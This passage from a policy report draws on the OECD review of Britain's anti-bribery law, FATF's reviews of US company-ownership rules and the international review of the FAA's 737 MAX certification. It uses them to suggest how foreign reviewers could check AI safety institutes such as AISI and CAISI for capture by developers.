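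Three Canadian and three French officials led the review, with help from OECD staff. According to their report, OECD's *United Kingdom* (2008), they sent the UK government 125 questions and visited London for three days in April 2008. The government left many questions unanswered, including some about BAE. Its reply did not refer to the questions, so the examiners struggled to tell which ones it had skipped.

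The examiners got some of the missing information from a lawsuit that two campaign groups had brought against the decision to drop the investigation. During the case, the government disclosed internal documents from the time, some of them redacted. These often allowed the examiners to analyse an issue that the government's answers had not covered. Reviewers of an AI institute should likewise start with information already disclosed through court cases and freedom-of-information requests.

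The Working Group adopted the report on 16 October 2008. The group was "disappointed and seriously concerned" about British law and asked the government for quarterly written progress reports. The nearest thing it had to a sanction was a warning that business partners and development banks might start to check British companies more carefully.

The Working Group had already urged Britain to change its law in 1999, 2002, 2005 and 2007, but the government maintained in 2005 that existing law complied with the Convention. Parliament passed the Bribery Act in April 2010, less than 18 months after the report. The Act created a specific offence of bribing a foreign official and made companies liable for failing to prevent bribery.

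The timing suggests that the report helped, but the government was also under other pressure. It had promised a law in June 2000 and was still promising one "next year" eight years later, Transparency International complained in *OECD report deplores UK anti-bribery record* (2008). The High Court ruled in April 2008 that dropping the BAE investigation had been unlawful, although the House of Lords overturned the ruling in July, according to CAAT's *International watchdog criticises cancellation of BAE investigation* (2008). The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, was already preparing a bill. American prosecutors were also investigating BAE, which suggested that they might prosecute British companies if Britain would not. In March 2010 the company pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to make false statements about its anti-bribery programme, among other things, and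 a court fined it $400 million.

The review probably helped to change the law, but the Serious Fraud Office never reopened the Al Yamamah investigation, even though the decision to drop it had prompted the review. Similarly, AISI might agree to record every call from a developer but never run a test that a manager had cancelled.

### The owners of American companies

Criminals can hide money in a company whose real owner nobody can identify. In 2006, FATF criticised American efforts to collect information about owners, according to ACAMS's *FATF Set to Criticize and Praise US AML Efforts in Mutual Evaluation*. FATF found in *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) that serious gaps in the law still kept the authorities from getting accurate information when they needed it.

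Congress responded with the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them. It was part of a large defence bill that became law on 1 January 2021, after Congress overrode a veto by President Trump, who had objected to other parts of the bill. Companies had to start reporting in January 2024.

In March 2024, less than three months after reporting began, FATF raised the American grade on company ownership from "non compliant", the lowest, to "largely compliant", the second highest. The grade covered the rules as written, not how well they worked. FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) also set the next progress report for the next full evaluation, two years away.

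The rules lasted about another year, until March 2025, when FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, exempted domestic companies. In August 2026 FinCEN announced that it was making the exemption permanent and would delete what American owners had already reported. Domestic companies had filed about 15 million reports by then. FinCEN cited privacy and information security, which many commenters on the rule had raised. Congress had not repealed the Act, and its watchdog, GAO, had told the Treasury in May to deal with the gaps resulting from the exemption (*Corporate Transparency*, 2026).

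FATF's assessors visited the United States in March 2026. In the report published on 1 December, they rated its system for identifying company owners as "low", the same as in 2016. They compared the 32 million companies that the original rule was meant to cover with an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year under the new one. FATF put the country on its more intensive follow-up track and gave it three years to remove the exemption for American owners.

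Three years from now, in late 2029, Trump will have been out of office since January, so his officials can leave the problem to their successors. Deleting the old reports may be harder to reverse. FinCEN has asked the National Archives for permission to dispose of them, and Pycraft had found no public decision by 1 December. If the Archives agrees, a later government could restore the reporting duty but would have to collect the information again.

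FATF's stronger threat is its "grey list" of weak jurisdictions, which is separate from the follow-up track. Türkiye, which was on the grey list until 2024, went onto the same track in 2026 with its own three-year deadline, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ministry rules out gray-list risk after FATF review*. Turkish officials have experienced being on the list, whereas American officials may reasonably doubt that their country will ever be on it.

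### Who applied the pressure

France was about as powerful as Britain, and its arms industry competed with BAE. Canada has a smaller economy but belongs to the G7. According to Hamblin (2016), in *FATF glosses over Delaware once more*, the assessors who reviewed the United States in 2016 came largely from the "Five Eyes", the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These allies are less powerful than the United States, but they are rich and have large financial sectors or long experience of working with American agencies.

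FATF carried out the 2026 evaluation jointly with its sister bodies for Asia and the Pacific and for the Caribbean, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026). Both sister bodies have many small members, but we do not know who wrote the criticism, so neither case is good evidence that a small state could embarrass a large one on its own. In both cases, the whole group adopted the report, and the reviewed government could not treat it as the opinion of one rival. A report on CAISI would similarly carry more weight if all the Network's non-host members adopted it than if Singapore published it alone.

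The foreign reviewers also had domestic allies. The US Justice Department used FATF's 2016 report to argue for a law on company ownership in *Financial Action Task Force Report Recognizes US Anti-Money Laundering*. British campaigners used the OECD's criticism in the same way. When a new American administration decided the ownership reporting rules were a burden, FATF could lower a grade but could not keep the rules in force. A report on CAISI would need readers in Congress, where some members have already asked why the center stopped publishing its evaluations. AISI's most useful critics are probably the House of Commons committees.

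Both cases took more than ten years from the first criticism to a new law, and an institute would test many generations of models in that time. But most of the changes reviewers would ask an institute to make, such as keeping a record of developers' comments, need no legislation. A director could order or cancel them within a week.

### What reviewers could publish

Reviewers could report many signs of capture without revealing how a model works or how to misuse it. The table suggests what to publish and what to withhold.

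| Subject | Public report | Confidential annex |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' comments on drafts | How many changes they asked for, how many the institute made, whether any softened a conclusion | Descriptions of weaknesses that the developer has not fixed |
| Cancelled tests | How many, who decided, the reason on file | The content of dangerous tests |
| Attempts left out of results | Number run, number reported, reasons for the difference | Full transcripts |
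| Contracts | Whether a developer can delay publication or end access without notice | Technical details of the model |
| Grading | How often the reviewers' grades differed from the institute's | Harmful answers and working jailbreaks |
| Conflicts of interest | The rules, the number of breaches, what managers did about them | Staff members' personal finances |

Suppose the reviewers wrote that AISI had left nine attempts out of its published results, seven because the test network failed and two for no recorded reason. Publishing this would tell a hacker nothing useful, but it would allow a member of Parliament to ask AISI why it left out those two.

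Reporting only totals does not always conceal a company's identity, because an institute tests models from only a handful of companies. If the reviewers reported that one developer had asked for a finding to be removed in June, journalists could probably guess which one. The company might call its request confidential, but a request to a public body is not a trade secret just because it is embarrassing. The reviewers should agree with the host on what counts as a trade secret before they start.

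The host's security officials would still want to black out some passages. They should mark each gap so that readers can see how much is missing, and give a reason for it. A retired judge with a security clearance could settle disputes. The annex could go to the legislators who already oversee the intelligence agencies, because otherwise the institute's own ministers might be the only people who see the full findings.

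### Checking after a year

Quarterly letters, like those the OECD demanded from Britain, would show whether the institute had started work on the advice. A follow-up team should return after a year to see whether the institute's staff were behaving differently. Most of this team could come from the original one, but a newcomer would be less attached to the original advice.

The reviewers should choose evaluations the institute has finished since the first visit and trace each from plan to publication. If the institute had promised to write its test plans in advance, they could compare the date of each plan with the date of the first query in the logs. If it had promised to record developers' comments, they could compare drafts with the published report and look for changes the record did not explain. A new written policy would not be enough. In 2024, FATF upgraded the United States for its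 new rules before anyone could know whether they would work or last.

The sample has to be large enough that it is likely to include a violation. Suppose an institute ran 40 evaluations during the year and broke its new rule in eight of them. Reviewers who picked five at random would miss all eight about 31% of the time. If they picked 12, they would miss all eight about 4% of the time.

Reviewers should also ask whether any developer has reduced the institute's access since the first report, and whether staff who spoke frankly for that report still have their jobs. If the institute refuses to show them the records for a recommendation, they should publish its status as "not verified" rather than the kinder "in progress", which nobody could disprove.

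### Signs that a review has failed

A government can ignore a good review, but outsiders can tell when it does. In its latest report, for example, FATF told the United States to remove a particular exemption, so anyone will be able to check in 2029 whether it has. A review fails when outsiders cannot tell what the reviewers examined, what they found or what should change.

| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to ask for |
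|---|---|---|
| The scope shrank after the visit | The team ran out of time | The original scope and the date of the change |
| Praise without evidence | The evidence is classified | How many files the team read, and who chose them |
| Advice that nobody can verify, such as "strengthen independence" | The reviewing states could not agree on anything firmer | A specific action, a person responsible and a deadline |
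| No list of unanswered questions | The institute answered them all | A statement from the reviewers confirming this |
| The institute had carried out every recommendation before publication | It fixed simple problems during the visit | The date of each change, and any advice dropped from the draft |
| The host announced the result weeks before the text appeared | Editing took longer than expected | The draft as the reviewing states adopted it |

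The most worrying of these is a scope that shrinks after the visit, because by then the host knows what the reviewers have found. If the reviewers had planned to cover contracts with developers and the published report left them out, readers would wonder what the contracts contained. The reviewers could guard against this by publishing the scope in advance and keeping the right to explain any gap themselves.

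Praise is harder to judge, because the institute may deserve it. Reviewers who conclude that AISI is independent should therefore report how many drafts they compared, how many changes developers asked for and how many of those AISI refused. If developers never asked for a change, the reviewers should report that AISI's independence is untested rather than confirmed.

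## How foreign aviation authorities reviewed the US regulator after the 737 MAX crashes

In 2019, officials from nine foreign aviation authorities examined how the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had approved the Boeing 737 MAX. Their review is the closest precedent for a foreign review of CAISI, because the FAA also deals with a powerful domestic company whose products the rest of the world uses.

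On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, bringing the total deaths to 346. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a sensor gave a false reading. The FAA had certified the MAX in 2017 after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees.

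### The FAA's invitation

The nine authorities had no right to inspect the FAA and came because it invited them, less than three weeks after it grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019. In *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee*, the team's chair, Hart (2019), said no aviation safety regulator had previously volunteered for an international peer review of its certification process and made the review public.

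Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, chartered the review. From 2013 to 2017, between two periods at the agency, he had worked for a trade association that Boeing belonged to, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Interview of Ali Bahrami* (2019). He told the committee's staff that he had not discussed the MAX with Boeing in those years and had first heard of MCAS after the Lion Air crash. Nothing suggests that he steered the review, but it would be awkward for a CAISI official with a similar history to commission one.

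Under its charter, the team reviewed whether the flight control system complied with the rules, whether the FAA had applied the right rules, and how certification could improve. The charter excluded the accident investigations and the decision to let the MAX fly again. Members could make recommendations that their colleagues disagreed with, and Hart said the team never measured consensus. No authority could therefore weaken another's criticism, but readers cannot tell whether one authority or nine supported a recommendation.

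The charter also let the chair and co-chair widen the review's scope, and they did so to comment on how the FAA responds after a crash. The FAA had expected the review to take 90 days, according to CAPA's *US FAA* (2019), but it took about five and a half months.

### The nine authorities

Hart had chaired the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, and had spent 14 years at the FAA. He took no pay from the FAA for the review. He was not an expert on certification, so he had no attachment to the usual way of doing it. The other 28 members came from NASA, the nine foreign authorities and the FAA, which chose staff who had not worked on the MAX.

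Four of the authorities had certified jet airliners designed at home. EASA, the European Union's agency, certifies Airbus aircraft, Brazil certifies Embraer's, and Canada certified the jet now sold as the Airbus A220. China had certified a regional jet and was testing a larger airliner. Japan was trying to certify a regional jet that Mitsubishi later cancelled. The remaining four, Australia, Indonesia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, had no large airliner of their own to certify. AIN's *International Panel To Convene on Max 8 Certification Probe* (2019), citing Reuters, listed Ethiopia among the participants in April, but Ethiopia was not on the final team.

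Hart gave a good reason for including countries that do not build airliners. When the FAA grounded the DC-10 in 1979 and the Boeing 787 in 2013, the faults were purely mechanical, so the manufacturer's country took the lead. When the MAX's automation failed, some pilots coped, including a Lion Air crew the day before the first crash, but others did not. The problem therefore concerned every country that trains and licenses pilots.

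It is much harder to tell what those four authorities contributed, because the Joint Authorities Technical Review's submission to the FAA, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), does not attribute any finding to a particular member. A few passages read as if they came from countries that buy aircraft. In one, the team notes that Boeing assumed pilots would react immediately, although co-pilots outside the United States may have far less than the 1,500 hours' experience that American airline pilots need. In another, it complains that other countries have to rely on the manufacturer's regulator to act in their interest. But a Canadian or European official could have written either passage. The review shows that a host state will admit such reviewers, but it shows very little about how good they were.

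Singapore later provided better evidence of its own ability. It suspended MAX flights on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did, and lifted the restrictions on 6 September 2021 after its own technical assessment. Its aviation authority said it had evaluated Boeing's design changes and nine months of data from flights that had resumed elsewhere (CAAS, 2021). The FAA and other authorities had already approved the changes by then, and checking a known repair is easier than finding an unknown fault.

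### What the team could see

The team met three times in Seattle, for four weeks in total. FAA and Boeing staff briefed its members, who then spent two weeks reading the certification documents that Boeing held. They divided into seven groups, with separate groups for Boeing's engineering practices, for delegation and for training.

They also did a little testing, and noticed that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the forces pilots would feel in flight when adjusting the stabilizer (the small horizontal wing at the tail) with the hand wheel. During the review, Boeing flew a series of tight turns with the system containing MCAS switched off, and these showed nothing unsafe.

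US export controls kept some information from the team, even though airlines from the reviewers' own countries were flying the aircraft. International rules on accident investigations blocked access to more, and the team complained that this had made it less efficient. It could not see what Boeing had told FAA staff about MCAS in briefings, or establish how experienced the FAA's engineers were. It also had no maintenance experts, so it could not answer the charter's questions about training mechanics. Boeing and the FAA checked the team's facts before it finished.

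The largest gap in the team's review became public a week after it submitted its work on 11 October. In 2016, a Boeing technical pilot had written in a private message that he had unknowingly lied to regulators about the MCAS software. Boeing gave the messages to the Justice Department in February 2019 but did not give them to the FAA until 17 October. The team, which had thanked Boeing for its cooperation, knew that a description of MCAS had disappeared from the draft pilots' manual but treated this as a failure of procedure. In a January 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. A jury acquitted one of them in 2022, and prosecutors never charged the other.

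A team reviewing CAISI could easily have the same experience. OpenAI might answer every question but not volunteer a crucial email, and a team that relies on voluntary cooperation could not compel OpenAI to hand it over.

### MCAS

Boeing first designed the MAX's version of MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests it extended the software to low speeds, where the aircraft had unacceptable stall characteristics without it. Revision D of the software's requirements added the low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. Boeing last updated the safety assessment for revision C, and the team found no documented safety analysis of any later revision.

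The assessment also relied on pilots to react quickly. Boeing assumed they would take four seconds to recognise a fault and respond. In that time MCAS, which moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, would move it only about 1.1 degrees. The team could not find any study to support the FAA guidance behind this assumption. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected something to happen. Boeing also assumed that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would correct each in turn.

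The team also questioned some of Boeing's arithmetic. The rules allowed a failure classed as hazardous no more than about once in ten million flight hours. Boeing's assessment multiplied the chance of an MCAS failure by 1/1,000, the estimated probability that the aircraft was in a certain part of its flight envelope (its range of speeds and manoeuvres). On that reasoning, a system that failed once in 10,000 hours would pass. The team thought the 1/1,000 figure was meant for selecting test flights, not for this kind of calculation.

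Even so, the team found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding whether the MAX needed a completely new certificate. When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, the regulator examines the changes and whatever they affect. The sensor that gave MCAS false readings was the same as on the previous model, and MCAS did not affect it. Nobody had to examine it again, even though the danger came from its effect on the new software.

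The team wrote that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but that separate groups of its staff had received only fragments of information about it. The team believed that if the staff had understood MCAS, they would probably have asked for a special analysis and discovered that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' main pitch control. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that Boeing had withheld key information, which was blunter than the team's wording and closer to what Boeing later admitted.

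### Delegation and pressure on engineers

Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA initially delegated about 40% of the project's certification plans to Boeing and later delegated more. It at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own staff, but then delegated those as well.

The team concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, and that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation regulators use.

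It also reported signs of "undue pressure" on the Boeing engineers who made decisions on the FAA's behalf. The FAA's own office had already found this in interviews. An engineer with a concern had to try to resolve it inside Boeing's unit before involving the FAA's experts. Boeing allowed direct contact only on technical questions about how to show compliance, and the engineer then had to send the unit a summary.

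### The twelve recommendations

The table summarises the team's recommendations and suggests a similar question for reviewers of an AI safety institute.

| Subject | What the team asked the FAA to do | Question for an AI safety institute |
|---|---|---|
| Modified aircraft | Assess the whole aircraft and its crew when one part changes | Did staff test the model together with its tools and filters? |
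| Old rules | Bring rules and guidance up to date | Do the limits on each test still suit the latest models? |
| Consistency | Recheck the MAX against three rules and apply guidance evenly | Do all developers get the same treatment? |
| Changes during certification | Get involved early and follow every design change | Did staff retest the model after the developer changed it? |
| Delegation | Review staffing and protect Boeing's engineers from pressure | Can a developer's staff speak to the institute freely? |
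| Whole-system safety | Put safe design ahead of compliance | Could a dangerous model pass every test? |
| Human factors | Hire more specialists | Has anyone studied how users respond to the model's mistakes? |
| Development methods | Make manufacturers track their assumptions | Did staff record their assumptions and check them? |
| Operations | Involve people who know airline flying | Did staff consult the organisations that will use the model? |
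| Pilot training | Document what goes into manuals, and review training | Do users learn about known weaknesses? |
| Maintenance training | Study whether the guidance is adequate | No close equivalent |
| After a crash | Review how it manages risk, and share information abroad | How quickly does the institute warn other governments? |

### What changed in Washington

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS so that it compared two sensors, activated only once each time the nose rose too high, and could not overpower the pilots. The FAA had a separate panel evaluate the redesign. FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes the panel as an independent team of safety, systems and flight-test experts. Its members came from American agencies. Foreign regulators made their own decisions. EASA flew its own tests before clearing the aircraft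 in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023.

In December 2020, Congress passed a certification law that required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, such as how systems like MCAS work. The law also gave the FAA a say in which Boeing engineers could act on its behalf and introduced penalties for interfering with them. It set a two-year deadline, after which the FAA could not certify a new airliner without a modern crew-alerting system. The review team had noted that the MAX only partly met the latest alerting rule. When two more versions of the MAX were about to miss the deadline, Congress lifted it for them in exchange for other safety improvements.

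Other changes took longer. The team had urged the FAA to speed up a rule on system safety assessments that an advisory group had proposed in 2001. The FAA issued it in August 2024.

Pressure on Boeing's engineers was especially persistent. In February 2021, the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that Boeing's arrangements still did not give the engineers enough independence. That August, the FAA told Boeing that 35% of a small sample of these engineers had raised concerns about their independence. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing had reorganised the engineers' unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but had not eliminated them.

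By then the MAX had been in another serious accident. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Boeing's workers had removed the plug in the factory and put it back without four bolts. In June 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and named the FAA's ineffective audits and enforcement as a contributing cause. The FAA's administrator had already told senators that the agency had been too "hands off".

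The 2019 review examined how the FAA approves designs, not how it inspects factories, so the accident does not show that the FAA ignored the review. But in both cases the FAA had relied heavily on Boeing to check its own work. In September 2025 the FAA again let Boeing issue some of the certificates that individual MAX aircraft need before delivery, a power the agency had taken back in 2019.

As far as is publicly known, the nine authorities did not return to check on their recommendations, whereas the nuclear reviewers did so in 2014. Most of what outsiders know about the FAA's progress comes from American inspectors, investigators and legislators. Some of the harshest criticism also came from Americans, including House committee staff who had collected hundreds of thousands of pages of documents and in September 2020 called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient". Their criticism probably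 depended more on their access to records than on their nationality.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Foreign regulators had leverage over the FAA that nobody has over CAISI, because they could bar aircraft the FAA had approved. Singapore, which builds no airliners, kept the MAX out for two and a half years. Boeing needed those regulators to trust the FAA again. According to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*, the team's criticism was a blow to the FAA's long-standing primacy among regulators.

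A government could also keep an AI model off its own market, as the EU now can, but this would put little pressure on CAISI. The FAA had certified the MAX, so each grounding was a judgement on the FAA as well as on Boeing. CAISI does not approve models, so a ban would reflect on it only if the country had relied on CAISI's evaluations.

AI testing has weaker shared rules than aviation. Aviation authorities had worked for decades to align their certification standards, so a Brazilian engineer could check the MAX against rules she already used at home. Boeing also had to produce documents showing how the aircraft met each rule, which the team could read. The Network's guidance covers only some kinds of AI test, and no American law requires a developer to give CAISI similar documents. Reviewers of an AI institute would therefore depend much more on what its staff chose to write down.

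Better rules would not prevent every failure, since the MAX passed certification under some of the most detailed safety rules in any industry. A reviewer who only confirmed that AISI had followed the Network's guidance might likewise miss a danger the guidance did not cover.

If their governments agreed, CAISI or AISI could invite a foreign review now, as the FAA did, but neither has faced nearly as much pressure as the FAA did after the second crash.

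Hart's argument about pilots applies partly to AI. A model may fail in Kiswahili, or give dangerous advice that people in Nairobi would be especially likely to follow, and Kenyan officials would understand these failures better than Americans would. But they would have no such advantage in judging whether a model can break into a simulated company network, and AISI and CAISI now concentrate on tests of that kind.

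Boeing applied to certify the MAX in 2012, and the aircraft will probably fly for decades, so advice from 2019 was still useful in 2024. Advice about a single AI model would become outdated much faster, so reviewers of an institute should focus on procedures that stay the same from one model to the next.

One of those procedures is version tracking. The FAA certified revision E of the MCAS requirements, although Boeing's safety analysis had stopped at revision C. AI developers also change models between testing and release, as OpenAI said it had done with the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. The reviewers could use the 2019 team's method by finding the last version the institute tested and the version the company released, and then asking who examined the differences.
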